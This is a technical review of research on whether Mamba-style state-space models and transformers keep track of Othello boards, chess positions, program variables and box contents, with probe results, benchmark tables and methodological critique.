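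Some evidence from transformers suggests that models learn to represent the board because it helps them predict later moves. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) compares an ordinary six-layer Othello transformer with one trained "myopically", so that the activations at each token are optimised only for the prediction at that token. Probes recovered much less of the board from the myopic model. That model also trained less stably and never matched the ordinary model's performance, which may explain part of the difference. Training could favour preparing for later moves even more strongly in a Mamba, because it has no direct access to the transcript when it predicts them.

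### New tasks about the board

Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the networks on three questions: whether the board has more black or white discs, whether Black has more discs in the top half or the bottom half, and whether Black has more discs along the edges. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first for untrained and then for pretrained networks.

| Network | More black or white | Top or bottom half | Edges |
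|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 75.5 / 79.2 | 80.6 / 85.6 | 81.6 / 96.4 |
| LSTM | 78.6 / 90.1 | 86.4 / 92.7 | 95.3 / 98.2 |
| Transformer | 75.4 / 95.6 | 85.5 / 96.5 | 96.7 / 99.6 |
| Mamba | 81.6 / 93.7 | 88.8 / 93.1 | 95.2 / 98.9 |
| Mamba-2 | 82.1 / 97.0 | 89.1 / 97.6 | 96.9 / 99.5 |

Pretraining helped every network on every task. It reduced Mamba's errors on the first question by about two thirds and Mamba-2's by more than four fifths. Counting black discs requires information about colours, so learning to predict moves evidently gave both SSMs something that helped them compute colours, even if it was not a complete representation of the board. The transformer also improved, although pretraining had lowered its inductive bias score.

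This is hard to reconcile with Vafa and colleagues' claim that networks with better inductive bias transfer better. They support the claim by correlating the results with the ratio R-IB / (1 − D-IB), but report the size of each correlation without its sign. For the loss on the three tasks, the sizes are 0.46, 0.61 and 0.97. Recalculating the correlations from the published scores of all ten networks gives nearly identical sizes, but the sign is positive, so networks with a higher ratio had a higher loss. Much of the effect comes from the untrained RNN, which transfers badly and has a ratio of about 23 because its D-IB is 0.990. Without it, the sign is still positive on all three tasks. The ratio is also a poor summary because it becomes very large for a network whose predictions on different boards are close to random. The transfer results are better read on their own, as evidence that pretraining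 helps with questions about the board.

### Readable, used and general

Othello-GPT can have a weak inductive bias even though its linear probes recover more than 90% of the headroom above Garg's no-flips baseline, partly because the tests measure different things. Linear probes show that the board is readable from the hidden states, and edits show that the network uses it to choose moves. The inductive bias probe changes the network's weights and shows which of the available features most influence its answers on a new task.

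A network could represent the board perfectly in its activations and still score badly on the inductive bias probe. Its activations might also record which squares the players filled most recently, and fine-tuning can usually fit random labels on 100 games with either kind of information. If the recent moves have larger activations, fine-tuning may rely mainly on them, and the network will then give different answers for two move sequences that lead to the same board. That would be a weakness for anyone hoping to reuse the network with little data, but it would not mean that the board was missing from the activations.

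*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (jylin04, JackS and colleagues, 2024) found local rules in the transformer, and Vafa and colleagues cite this result to support their reading. The two findings are consistent, but the inductive bias probe can't show which rules a network uses.

The evidence for Mamba is uneven. Vafa and colleagues measured its generalisation directly, but their board reconstruction test involved fine-tuning, which could have changed the activations as well as the readout. The test therefore does not show what the pretrained model already contained. No published study appears to have trained a board probe on the recurrent state or residual stream of an Othello Mamba, or to have edited either one.

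A Mamba would in one respect be a better subject for editing than Othello-GPT. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) argues that researchers should ideally edit a *cut*, a set of activations through which all information from the input must pass to reach the output. Li and colleagues edited several layers at the latest token, which is not a cut, because information from earlier tokens can bypass the edited activations. In a Mamba, the recurrent states and convolution windows of all layers, taken after move 20, form a cut because the first 20 moves can affect later predictions only through them. Their total size is the same after every move.

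### Would a Mamba store black and white, or mine and yours?

R-IB and D-IB depend only on whether two boards are equal, so they can't show how a network labels the discs. Mamba's update rule suggests that its recurrent state would store absolute colours, unlike Othello-GPT's residual stream, but no published experiment appears to have tested this. Counting how often the labels change over a game gives an idea of how much the choice of labelling matters.

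Suppose there are 33 discs on the board and Black plays a move that flips three. If the recurrent state stores discs as black or white, three stored values change and one is added. If it stores them as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player whose turn it is, the three flipped discs keep their labels because both their colour and the player to move have changed. The other 30 labels all change. In a 60-move game without passes, the numbers of discs on the board before each move add up to 2,010. If 150 discs were flipped during the game, storing absolute colours would require 150 changes, and storing relative ones would require 1,860.

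A layer with a transition of −1 could make all the relative changes at once and handle the flipped discs as exceptions. Mamba has no such transition, so it would have to rewrite each value using colours supplied by the layers below. If those layers already represent the colours, the extra rewriting would seem to achieve little.

Converting absolute colours into relative ones at the readout also requires a signal for whose turn it is. If the players always alternate, this is the parity of the move number, which a Mamba can compute for a game of at most 60 moves. All channels in a Mamba layer share the same C_t, so a single turn signal that reverses the sign of C_t would convert every black/white value stored in that layer into mine/yours.

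One could test this argument by training an ordinary Mamba and one with transitions from −1 to 1 on the same games, then probing both models' recurrent states with both sets of labels. If the argument is right, a linear probe on the ordinary Mamba's state should do better with black and white labels, while a probe on the other model could do better with either set.

Related architectures provide only loose supporting evidence. *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* (2025) reports that a version of its linear recurrent network with eigenvalues from −1 to 1 was useful for Othello. The models, with 9 and 26 million parameters, had to search for good moves, and their input included the current board and the player to move. The negative eigenvalues may therefore have helped with something other than tracking disc colours.

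### What happens when a player passes

In Othello, a player without a legal move must pass. A transcript that lists only the filled squares has no token for a pass, so two tokens in a row come from the opponent. After that, inferring the player from whether the move number is odd or even gives the wrong answer until another pass restores the pattern.

Passing affects the probes as well as the models. Nanda and colleagues label Black's discs "mine" at every odd step and White's at every even step. After a single pass, this rule gives every disc the opposite of its correct label for the player to move. Passes are uncommon and tend to come late in the game, so the probes' high average accuracy doesn't show how Othello-GPT handles such positions.

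A Mamba also cannot get the turn right by counting tokens. To recognise a pass, it has to work out from the whole board that the next player has no legal move. A useful probe would therefore use only positions after an odd number of passes, where labels based on the move number are the exact opposite of labels based on the actual player. Even a modest probe could then tell which labels the model follows. No published probe appears to have made this comparison on either architecture. If a Mamba stores absolute colours and misses a pass, only its turn signal would be wrong at first. A black/white probe on the recurrent state should still read the discs correctly until the model applies the next move for the wrong player.

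## Does a Mamba trained on chess keep track of the position?

Chess is a harder test than Othello of whether a state-space model can update a stored position, because the model has to transfer a piece's identity from one square to another, whereas an Othello disc stays on its square and only changes colour. HaileyStormC trained a Mamba to predict the text of chess games and searched its activations for information about the position. Walker and Lyons trained several architectures, including Mamba-2 and Mamba-3, to output the position directly.

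### Learning chess from game text

HaileyStormC's self-published 2024 report mainly compares a Mamba and a transformer with about 50 million parameters each. Both read games one character at a time and trained on 97.4 million games with the same hyperparameters. The games came from Lichess, an online chess server, and White won all of them, so a model that imitated White's moves was imitating the winner.

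The models then played against lc0, a chess engine that evaluates positions with a neural network. HaileyStormC used an lc0 network slightly weaker than the lowest skill level of Stockfish, another engine. Mamba won 74.9% of its games and the transformer 71.2%. When the games began with 20 random moves, Mamba won 45.6% and the transformer 42.4%.

These gaps are small. If each figure came from 1,000 games, as in HaileyStormC's tests against Stockfish, the standard error of each gap would be about 2 percentage points. HaileyStormC also tried three shapes of Mamba at this size but doesn't mention doing the same for the transformer. Still, Mamba had the higher win rate throughout training, so its lead is probably not due to chance in a single evaluation.

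Win rates are weak evidence of board tracking. Random opening moves can lose a piece or expose a king, and even a model that tracked the position perfectly would then win less often. The random openings lowered Mamba's win rate by 29.3 points and the transformer's by 28.8. HaileyStormC takes this similarity as a sign that Mamba's internal state is stable, but the drops could also be similar because the openings left both models in equally bad positions.

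The rate of illegal moves is more informative, because the models could propose any move and forfeited a game only after five illegal attempts. In the games against Stockfish, Mamba proposed fewer illegal moves than the transformer at both checkpoints HaileyStormC tested. To avoid illegal moves, a model needs some information about where the pieces are, but it doesn't need the whole board. For example, Nf3 is legal only if one of the player's knights can reach f3, and most other squares don't affect that.

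HaileyStormC also compared smaller Mambas with different recurrent state sizes, trained on about 10 million games. One had 14 layers, a width of 275 and a state dimension of 32. Another had 16 layers, a width of 336 and a state dimension of 16. With the usual expansion factor of 2, their recurrent states contain 246,400 and 172,032 numbers. The model with the smaller state won clearly more often, and the two made illegal moves at similar rates. This fits the earlier estimate that a single layer has ample room to store a chess position. But HaileyStormC used a very low learning rate in these runs because of misleading results from earlier evaluations, in which a bug had corrupted the letter "c".

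### Probes for material and advantage

HaileyStormC trained linear probes on the Mamba's activations from 14,000 games to predict lc0's evaluation of the position after the model's latest move, the change in evaluation that the move caused, and the material balance. Material balance is the difference between the two players' piece totals, counting one point for a pawn, three for a knight or bishop, and so on. The probes predicted material accurately in most layers and at most stages of 5,000 test games. HaileyStormC concludes that the model tracks the strength of its position, and that the results "provide evidence that it tracks board state / piece positions".

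The claim about piece positions is an inference, because none of the probes predicted what was on a square. Karvonen's probes on chess transformers had done that for all 64 squares, and HaileyStormC lists piece positions as a possible target for future work.

Material balance contains far less information than the board position. Without promotions, it ranges from −39 to 39, so its 79 possible values carry at most 6.3 bits, compared with up to 237 bits for the arrangement of the pieces. It stays at 0 until the first capture or promotion.

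A model can also calculate the material balance without a correct board. Consider the opening e4 e5 Nf3 Nc6 Nxe5 Nxe5, where "x" marks a capture. The last two moves have identical text, but White has taken a pawn and Black a knight, so White is two points behind. Counting captures would give a balance of 0. A record of the last piece to land on each square would give the right answer, because it would show a black pawn on e5 before the first capture and a white knight there before the second. Together with the starting position, this record identifies almost every captured piece. (En passant is an exception, because the captured pawn is not on the square where the capturing pawn lands.) But because the record doesn't need to mark squares as empty when pieces leave them, a model that relied on it would have a badly wrong board by the middle of the game. A probe for material can therefore score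 well even if the model doesn't track the position correctly, and HaileyStormC reports no baseline of this kind and none from an untrained network.

Another reason for caution is that HaileyStormC found almost no correlation between lc0's evaluation and the material balance across 1,500 games. This is surprising, since an extra rook usually wins a game, though HaileyStormC calls it expected. Material may have varied little among the positions compared, or the analysis may have measured one of the two quantities incorrectly.

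HaileyStormC doesn't specify whether the probes read the recurrent state or the residual stream. Some layers with low accuracy sat between layers with high accuracy. That would be odd in a residual stream, where each layer adds to the output of earlier layers, so the probes may have read each layer's separate output. HaileyStormC takes this pattern, along with good accuracy at the first layer for part of the game, as evidence that a single layer can build and use these representations. For material, a simpler possibility is that the first layer keeps a slowly decaying count of "x" characters in one entry of its state.

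HaileyStormC also edited the activations, but to improve the model's play. HaileyStormC subtracted the average activations in lost games from the average in won games, and added a multiple of the difference while the model was playing. This helped slightly in some conditions. Even a large improvement would not have shown whether the model uses an internal representation of the board. Karvonen tested that more directly by deleting single pieces from a transformer's activations.

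### Later chess models

No published study appears to have probed a chess SSM square by square since then. More recent work has used transformers. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026), for example, trains linear board probes on the final layer and applies them only at the last token of each move, because the move isn't complete before then. The same precaution would matter for HaileyStormC's models, which read a move such as Nf3 as three separate characters. Probing those models square by square is feasible, because the repository *chess mamba vs xformer* contains the trained models and the existing probe scripts.

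Researchers can also test board tracking without reading activations. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues, 2021) points out that they can probe the world state directly if the notation writes each move as a source square followed by a target square. They give the model the source square and see which targets it predicts. A model that predicts diagonal targets for a rook has lost track of the piece. This test works equally well for a transformer and a Mamba.

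Two undated model cards illustrate why good play isn't enough to show that a Mamba tracks the position. *ChessMamba* describes an engine that uses a ten-layer Mamba with 16.8 million parameters, which reads a game as a list of moves. The engine searches ahead from the current position and uses the network to evaluate the results. According to the card for its successor, *ChessMamba v2*, each layer of the first network retained only 52.9% of even its slowest-fading content from one ply (a move by one player) to the next. After seven plies, about 1% would be left. Ten layers in sequence could retain information from further back than one layer could, but probably not from the opening of a long game.

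The engine could still play whole games, at an estimated rating of 931, because conventional software kept the true board and removed illegal moves. The developer concluded that this software and the search "were carrying it". The network also gave different evaluations for the same board reached through different move orders. Vafa and colleagues' probe measures this kind of inconsistency in Othello. The second version receives the board as input, so it does not have to track it.

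An initial step size of 0.693 caused the short memory. With an entry of −1 in A, this gives a decay factor of exp(−0.693), or one half, and training barely changed it. HaileyStormC's model may have much longer memory, and measuring its decay factors would be an easy first check on whether its recurrent state could hold a position.

### Training a model to output the position

Walker and Lyons trained networks to output the full position after every move of 10 million Lichess games. Each position has 75 labels:

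- 64 for the contents of the squares;
- seven for the side to move, castling rights and en passant captures;
- four for two counters, one for the number of the current move and one for the plies since the last capture or pawn move. Each counter takes two labels because the network outputs it as two bytes.

Their main measure is exact-state accuracy, the share of positions in which all 75 labels are correct. This is much stricter than accuracy per label. Their smallest transformer got 95.83% of the labels right in real games, but only 26.69% of the positions.

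They compared a transformer with three recurrent architectures, Mamba-3, Gated DeltaNet and SLiCE. Gated DeltaNet adds a decay factor to DeltaNet, and the main version allows negative eigenvalues. SLiCE has a transition matrix made of 8 × 8 blocks, so each entry of the state can mix with seven others. Walker and colleagues had developed it earlier. Each architecture came in four sizes, with 1, 2, 4 and 6 layers and roughly 3, 8, 17–21 and 35–43 million parameters respectively.

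One test set contains 10,000 human games that the networks had not trained on. Another contains 10,000 games in which both players choose legal moves at random. The random games soon reach positions that look nothing like those in human games, so guesses based on common openings or typical piece placement no longer help. They are also longer, averaging 328 plies compared with 69 for the human games. To separate the effect of strange positions from that of length, Walker and Lyons made a further test set by cutting the random games to the lengths of the human ones.

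The table gives exact-state accuracy in per cent, first on human games and then on the length-matched random games. It includes Mamba-2, which Walker and Lyons trained as a less expressive alternative to Mamba-3.

| Network | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | 6 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 26.69 / 12.38 | 74.44 / 39.10 | 99.86 / 92.51 | 99.96 / 97.38 |
| SLiCE | 41.23 / 19.44 | 96.57 / 74.65 | 99.85 / 94.40 | 99.95 / 96.60 |
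| Gated DeltaNet | 49.47 / 23.68 | 99.12 / 88.43 | 99.93 / 98.06 | 99.96 / 98.71 |
| Mamba-3 | 51.97 / 26.47 | 98.13 / 81.62 | 99.94 / 97.52 | 99.99 / 99.03 |
| Mamba-2 | 46.41 / 23.10 | 94.40 / 68.42 | 99.80 / 94.20 | 99.88 / 95.80 |

With two layers, every recurrent network does far better than the transformer. With six layers, all five networks are almost perfect on human games and differ only on random games.

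Memorisation can't explain the results on human games. About 17% of the test positions come from opening sequences that also occur in the training games, but the four main six-layer networks got 99.93% to 99.98% of the other positions right. Unfamiliar moves can't explain the drop on random games either. The random games contain only 1,968 different combinations of source square, target square and promotion, all of which occur in the training games.

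The remaining errors are concentrated in a few games. The six-layer Mamba-3 made at least one mistake in 10.6% of the length-matched random games. Since it got only 0.97% of all positions wrong, a game with any mistake had about six wrong positions out of 70 on average. A network that stored the board and put a knight on the wrong square should keep misplacing it until it moves or is captured. So either most mistakes happen near the end of a game, or the network often recovers from them. The published averages can't distinguish these cases, though doing so would help show whether the network updates a stored board or partly recomputes it from earlier moves.

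### Long games and the move counter

On the full-length random games, the six-layer Mamba-3 got 81.13% of positions exactly right, followed by SLiCE with 73.46%, the transformer with 72.93% and Gated DeltaNet with 61.19%. Gated DeltaNet was a close second on the shorter versions of the same games.

Most of its fall comes from counting moves. Walker and Lyons scored each part of the position separately:

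| Six-layer network | All 64 squares | Side to move, castling, en passant | Both counters | All 75 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 81.25 | 97.53 | 84.85 | 72.93 |
| SLiCE | 84.97 | 98.34 | 84.77 | 73.46 |
| Mamba-3 | 92.08 | 99.26 | 86.99 | 81.13 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 87.44 | 99.93 | 65.92 | 61.19 |

Gated DeltaNet's board is the second most accurate. Its exact-state accuracy was 86.80% between plies 160 and 180 but only 13.23% between plies 240 and 260. It still got 98.60% of individual labels right in the later range, or about one wrong label per position. One wrong byte in a counter would be enough to explain the low exact-state accuracy.

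The way the networks output the counters probably makes long games harder. A network has to learn each of a byte's 256 possible values as a separate label. Few human games last 120 moves, so the networks had few training examples of higher move numbers. From move 256 onwards, the number no longer fits into one byte, so the second byte has to change from 0 to 1, which would have happened in almost no human game. This may be part of why all four networks score 0% between plies 500 and 520, even though they still get 93% to 97% of individual labels right.

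The board scores are therefore a better guide to position tracking than the combined scores. Mamba-3's 92% is impressive because the random games are nearly five times as long as the average game it trained on.

A chess model can determine the side to move from the latest move and the board. If the piece that just moved is white, it's Black's turn. The model doesn't have to compute whether the number of plies in the whole game is odd or even, so the theorems about parity don't make this label hard.

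### How much does the transition matter?

The networks in this comparison differ in how easily they can move a piece whose identity the notation leaves out. Suppose one part of the recurrent state has an entry for each square, with 5 standing for a white bishop and 0 for an empty square. The move d3c4 takes a bishop to an empty square. The two relevant entries should change from (5, 0) to (0, 5), which is a swap. A single Householder matrix with β = 2 can do this if v is (1, −1)/√2 on those two squares and 0 everywhere else:

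(I − 2 v vᵀ) (5, 0)ᵀ = (5, 0)ᵀ − (5, −5)ᵀ = (0, 5)ᵀ

The matrix depends only on the names of the squares. It would move a queen or a pawn in the same way, so the layer doesn't need to identify the piece on d3. A capture takes two matrices, one to erase the target square and one to make the swap. Mamba-2 has no such transition and needs a lower layer to supply the 5.

Gated DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues can make such swaps, but Walker and Lyons's version couldn't implement this scheme exactly in one head, because each head has only 48 dimensions for 64 squares. No one appears to have checked whether the trained network does anything similar. Its results partly fit the idea. With two layers, it scores best on random games despite having fewer parameters than the other main networks of that depth.

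Walker and Lyons tested the role of the transition by replacing each recurrent network with a related but less expressive one. The table shows the percentage-point difference in exact-state accuracy on the length-matched random games.

| Layers | SLiCE: blocks minus diagonal | Mamba-3 minus Mamba-2 | Gated DeltaNet: negative eigenvalues allowed minus positive only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +9.62 | +3.37 | +1.15 |
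| 2 | +22.18 | +13.20 | +8.05 |
| 4 | +7.51 | +3.33 | +2.00 |
| 6 | +5.34 | +3.23 | −0.15 |

The more expressive version does better in eleven of the twelve comparisons. The exception is the six-layer Gated DeltaNet, where the version restricted to positive eigenvalues scored 98.87% and the other 98.71%. On full-length random games the two were practically tied, at 61.17% and 61.19%. The Gated DeltaNet comparison is the cleanest of the three because both versions have exactly the same number of parameters. Negative eigenvalues evidently help a shallow Gated DeltaNet, but a six-layer one seems to do as well without them.

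Extra depth helped both networks. Mamba-3's lead over Mamba-2 shrank from 13.20 percentage points with two layers to 3.23 with six, but its relative advantage grew. Mamba-2 made 1.7 times as many errors as Mamba-3 with two layers and 4.3 times as many with six.

Mamba-3 has 3% to 7% more parameters than Mamba-2 at each depth, but this is unlikely to explain the difference, since the four-layer Mamba-3 scored 97.52% with 21 million parameters and the six-layer Mamba-2 scored 95.80% with 41 million. Tuning is a more serious concern, because Walker and Lyons chose learning rates and other settings through 1,728 short training runs that covered only the four main architectures. Mamba-2 apparently had no search of its own, so some of the gap could come from settings that suited Mamba-3 better. Mamba-3 also differs from Mamba-2 in more than its rotations, so we can't tell from this comparison which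 change helped.

Walker and Lyons also report no repeated training runs, so their confidence intervals only reflect which games were in the test set. For the six-layer Gated DeltaNet, the interval excludes zero (−0.25 to −0.06 points), but retraining both versions from different random starting weights could easily reverse such a small difference. A gap of 13 points is much less likely to disappear.

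### Why Mamba-2 does better than the theory might suggest

Merrill and colleagues' chess construction implies that no fixed-depth Mamba-2 or Mamba-3 can track positions in this notation exactly at every length. Mamba-2 can't even solve parity, but it still reproduced 95.80% of the positions in random games of human length, and its two-layer version reproduced 68.42%.

Part of the explanation is that these games are short. The geometry of chess moves probably helps too. Only a knight can move from g1 to f3, so the move itself identifies the piece. Mamba-2 can then overwrite f3 with "knight" and clear g1, however the knight got there. But a bishop, queen, king or capturing pawn could play d3c4. To identify the piece, the network needs a record of what was on d3, which may depend on an earlier ambiguous move. Merrill and colleagues' proof relies on moves that either a rook or a queen could make,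 so the text never reveals which piece moved. Ordinary and random games contain many moves that do identify the piece.

If this explanation is right, Mamba-2 should confuse queens with rooks and bishops far more often than it misidentifies knights, but Walker and Lyons don't break down the errors by piece. Another test would be to give the networks long games made up of the rook and queen manoeuvres from the proof, which random play rarely produces at length.

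Longer games widen the gap between the two versions of Mamba. On the full-length random games, the six-layer Mamba-2 got 50.02% of positions right and Mamba-3 got 81.13%. One would expect this if Mamba-2 relied more on approximations that work only for a limited number of moves. But some of the 31-point difference may again come from the counters, and there are no separate scores for Mamba-2's board. Recurrence alone isn't sufficient either, since the six-layer transformer beat Mamba-2 on both sets of random games.

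### A board learned from labels

Walker and Lyons's networks are trained to output the correct board after every move, so their success shows that the architectures can learn to compute a chess position well. It doesn't show that a network would build the same board if it only had to predict the next move. Each of the 75 outputs works much like a probe on the final layer, except that the network is trained along with it and learns to make the answer easy to read. The outputs also don't show what the recurrent states contain, because they only use what reaches the last layer at the current token.

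HaileyStormC's Mamba, by contrast, was trained to predict the next character and received no boards, but the probes tested only summaries of the position. A direct comparison would require training two copies of the same Mamba-3, one on next moves and the other on positions, and then fitting the same 75 outputs to the frozen next-move model. If the next-move model scored far lower, the architecture could not be the reason. The model might not store the board, or it might store it in a form that those outputs can't read. Probes on the recurrent states could help to tell which.

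## Do state-space language models keep track of entities and variables?

In a game transcript, every token belongs to a move. Ordinary text mixes changes to the world with everything else, and a language model has to follow whatever people, objects and quantities the text happens to mention. *Entity tracking* is the task of keeping the properties or locations of named things up to date as a text changes them. Researchers often test it with a boxes task that Kim and Schuster introduced in 2023. An example might read:

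> The key is in Box 0, the cup is in Box 1, the map is in Box 2. Put the pen into Box 1. Move the key in Box 0 to Box 1. Remove the cup from Box 1. Box 1 contains the

A correct continuation names the pen and the key. Tracking variables in a computer program is the same problem as tracking the contents of boxes, and programs make it easier to see which updates are hard for an SSM.

### Resets, copies and swaps

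The program below uses two variables, a and b, and a temporary one, t.

| Line | Kind of update | a | b | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 3 | reset | 3 | – | – |
| b = 7 | reset | 3 | 7 | – |
| a = 5 | reset | 5 | 7 | – |
| t = a | copy | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| a = b | copy | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| b = t | copy | 7 | 5 | 5 |

The first three lines assign constants that appear in the text, so a diagonal recurrence can multiply the old entry by 0 and write the new value. But the line t = a doesn't contain the 5 it assigns. If the state is the list (a, b, t), the transition matrix needs a 1 to carry the first entry into the third, and a diagonal matrix has a 0 in that place. A Mamba layer therefore has to receive the 5 from a lower layer. When the program later copies t into b, the 5 in t is itself a copy, so this simple scheme needs another layer.

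The last three lines together swap a and b. With five variables and a spare one, a program made only of copies can produce any permutation of five values. By the impossibility results for S5, then, no Mamba of fixed depth can track all such programs at every length.

Ordinary recurrent networks don't have this difficulty moving stored values. *Episodic Memory Theory for the Mechanistic Interpretation of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) describes networks that keep each variable in its own subspace of the hidden state and copy each subspace's contents into the neighbouring one at every step.

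The boxes task is easier than it looks, because each operation names the object. "Move the key in Box 0 to Box 1" makes one fact false (the key is in Box 0) and another true (the key is in Box 1), whatever the state was before. With 100 possible objects and seven boxes there are 700 such facts, and each operation resets one or two of them. An operation like "Swap the contents of Box 0 and Box 1" would be much harder to track, because the update would depend on what the boxes contain.

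### Overwriting one name and leaving the rest

Even a reset takes some care when many names share one recurrent state. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) constructs a circuit with which Mamba can store pairs of tokens, such as a name and its value. The short convolution joins each token to the one before it, and the layer adds the pair to its state under a key computed from the name:

h_t = the sum, over all j up to t, of x̂_j B_jᵀ

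Here x̂_j is the pair and B_j is the key. To look up a name, the layer sets C_t to the matching key and computes h_t C_t, which weights each stored pair by the dot product of its key and C_t. If different names have nearly perpendicular keys, the other pairs get weights near zero, leaving mostly the right value.

This works as long as each name has only one value. If the text sets a = 3 and later a = 5, both pairs match the key for a, and the lookup returns a mixture of 3 and 5. Mamba can weaken the old pair, but doing so also weakens the values stored under other names in the same channel.

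DeltaNet can erase a single name. Its full update, including the write, is

H_t = (I − β k kᵀ) H_(t-1) + β k vᵀ

where k is a key of length 1 and v is the new value. With β = 1, the first term removes whatever H_(t-1) held under k, the second writes v there, and values under perpendicular keys stay as they were. This is an exact reset of one variable.

### Learning from a running program

The group experiments described earlier gave models the correct state after every action during training. Language models don't get this help because they learn by predicting the next token of a text. Siems and colleagues therefore turned permutations into records of an interactive Python session. Each command shuffles the values of some variables, and occasionally a print statement shows one variable's value. To predict what Python will print, a model has to work out the effect of the commands so far. With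 five variables, a single print statement only narrows the 120 possible orders to 24. If Python printed all five values, a model could ignore everything before that printout.

They first fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a small pretrained transformer, on sessions of 64 commands. When each command was a single swap, the model's accuracy fell as the print statements became rarer, from one after every command to one after every four. When each command could be any permutation, the model didn't learn the task.

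They then trained three models of about 280 million parameters from scratch: a transformer, a standard DeltaNet with eigenvalues from 0 to 1, and a DeltaNet with eigenvalues from −1 to 1. Every command was an arbitrary permutation of five variables. The training curriculum had four stages of 15,000 sessions each, starting with 8 commands per session and a print statement after each command, and ending with 64 commands and a print statement after every eighth. Test sessions could have twice as many commands or more, with longer gaps between print statements. On sessions of 128 commands with a print statement after every sixteenth, only the DeltaNet that allowed negative eigenvalues tracked the variables reliably, and it did so in all five training runs. The transformer did not learn to track them even within the training curriculum.

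The result seems surprising because, in experiments by Grazzi and colleagues, the same kind of DeltaNet failed before sequences reached 30 tokens when every token was an arbitrary permutation of five objects. A Python command takes several tokens, and the extra ones probably help in the same way as the blank tokens that Grazzi and colleagues added after each permutation.

Siems and colleagues did not train a Mamba model. Standard DeltaNet is the closest comparison, and its failure suggests that Mamba would fail too, since Mamba's transitions are even more restricted.

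Programs often combine tracking with looking things up. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, give an example with a long list of bits and five variables that each contain a position in the list. The program swaps the variables many times and then asks for the bit at position a. A model has to know where a points after the swaps and also remember an arbitrary list, which eventually outgrows any fixed-size state. They prove that a hybrid of attention and Gated DeltaNet layers can solve the problem at any length, while neither a transformer nor a recurrent network can do so alone. (For transformers, the proof assumes that TC0 and NC1 differ.)

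Their small trained models behaved accordingly. As the number of swaps grew, the transformer's tracking accuracy fell quickly, while Gated DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues and the hybrid stayed nearly perfect. On long lists, Gated DeltaNet got worse at retrieving bits, but the transformer and the hybrid did not. Only the hybrid remained accurate on the combined task.

Whether this helps with real programming is less clear. Merrill, Li and colleagues also trained a hybrid language model with 7 billion parameters and compared it with Olmo 3, a similar transformer. After pretraining, the hybrid scored 17.1 on coding benchmarks and the transformer scored 19.6. After a further stage of training, the hybrid was slightly ahead, at 32.9 to 32.1. The hybrid also led by several points on other subjects, which suggests that it was the better model overall, but the scores don't show any special advantage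 in code.

### When the text hides a step

The Python sessions show exactly what each command does, but Siems and colleagues point out that real programs often don't. A branch may depend on a random number or on a reply from another computer, so a reader can know only how likely each outcome is. The same uncertainty arises when a model skips a loop that would take a lot of computation, or has to infer a program's input from its output.

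Suppose variables b and c hold known values, and the program swaps them with probability one half. Each variable now has a 50% chance of holding its original value. If the program then prints b and its value is unchanged, c must be unchanged too.

A linear recurrence has trouble with that last step. Suppose one entry of the state stores the probability that c holds its original value. The possible swap lowers it from 1 to 0.5. When the program prints b, the layer can write a 1 into b's entry, because the printed text gives b's value. That text doesn't mention c, so c's entry stays at 0.5. To restore it to 1, the layer would have to divide by the total probability of the outcomes that remain possible, and dividing by a stored number isn't a linear operation. If the program repeats these two commands, the entry falls to 0.25, then 0.125, and is below one billionth after 30 rounds, even though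 c's value is certain after every round.

The readout can do the division instead, as long as the number is still large enough to distinguish from rounding error. A print statement that shows c also fixes the problem, because the layer can then write a new 1. The problem is therefore worst when a program repeatedly reveals some variables and never reveals others. The model could instead store a probability for every possible order of the variables, but then revealing only some of the variables can't repair the loss, because the text doesn't determine which of the remaining orders should get more weight.

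Siems and colleagues derived these failures for two natural ways of storing the probabilities, but didn't test them on trained models. They acknowledge that a linear network could round the probabilities and treat each combination as a separate state. With ten variables and ten levels of probability, that would take about 10^81 states. Other encodings may exist, and a network with several layers can apply nonlinear functions between layers. The derivation is a good reason to expect trouble on real code, but it doesn't prove that success is impossible. It also applies to Mamba, because it relies only on the recurrence being linear.

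### Do transformers update the boxes as they read?

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for the contents of the boxes in the activations of pretrained transformer language models, mainly Gemma-2-2B, CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B. Some experiments also included Qwen and Mistral transformers.

Each text described seven boxes, changed their contents up to twelve times and ended with an incomplete sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". Tang and colleagues trained three sets of linear probes on the residual stream at the last word, with one probe in each set for each of 100 objects:

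- global probes predicted which box the object was in, or that it was in none;
- local probes predicted whether the object was in the box that the last sentence asks about;
- mention probes predicted whether the text had mentioned the object at all.

For objects mentioned in the text, CodeLlama's global probes stayed below 30% accuracy at every layer, compared with about 12% for guessing. Its local probes reached nearly 90%. The mention probes were also accurate, so the residual stream contained some information about all the objects, but not about where they were.

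The 50% that Tang and colleagues give for guessing is too low a baseline for judging the 90% accuracy. Most mentioned objects are in one of the other six boxes, so always answering "no" would be right roughly six times in seven. Precision, the share of "yes" answers that are correct, is more informative. It was 57% for the local probes, compared with about 14% for picking at random among the mentioned objects, so the probes did detect some information about which box an object is in.

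Tang and colleagues tested whether the models had worked out a box's contents by the time its number appeared in an operation, by training probes on the final layer at each of those numbers. Accuracy was 88% for CodeLlama and 85% for Llama, but precision was only 13% and 15%, about what a probe would achieve by detecting only which objects had appeared. They conclude that the models don't update the boxes as they read. Instead, attention gathers the relevant objects from the whole text once the last sentence names a box.

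Probes for the box's earlier contents reached their best accuracy at about the same layers as probes for its final contents, so the models didn't go through the operations in order from layer to layer, either. By contrast, Li, Guo and Andreas found that transformers trained on permutations combine them over successive layers. Tang and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the wording of the boxes task, which names the object in every operation, so a model can often answer without following the sequence.

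Tang and colleagues' findings are limited because they probed the models in a set-up where the models did the task poorly. Without worked examples in the prompt, Llama gave the exact contents of a box after one change to it in 28.8% of cases, compared with 91.3% with two worked examples. A model that tracks the boxes well might represent them differently.

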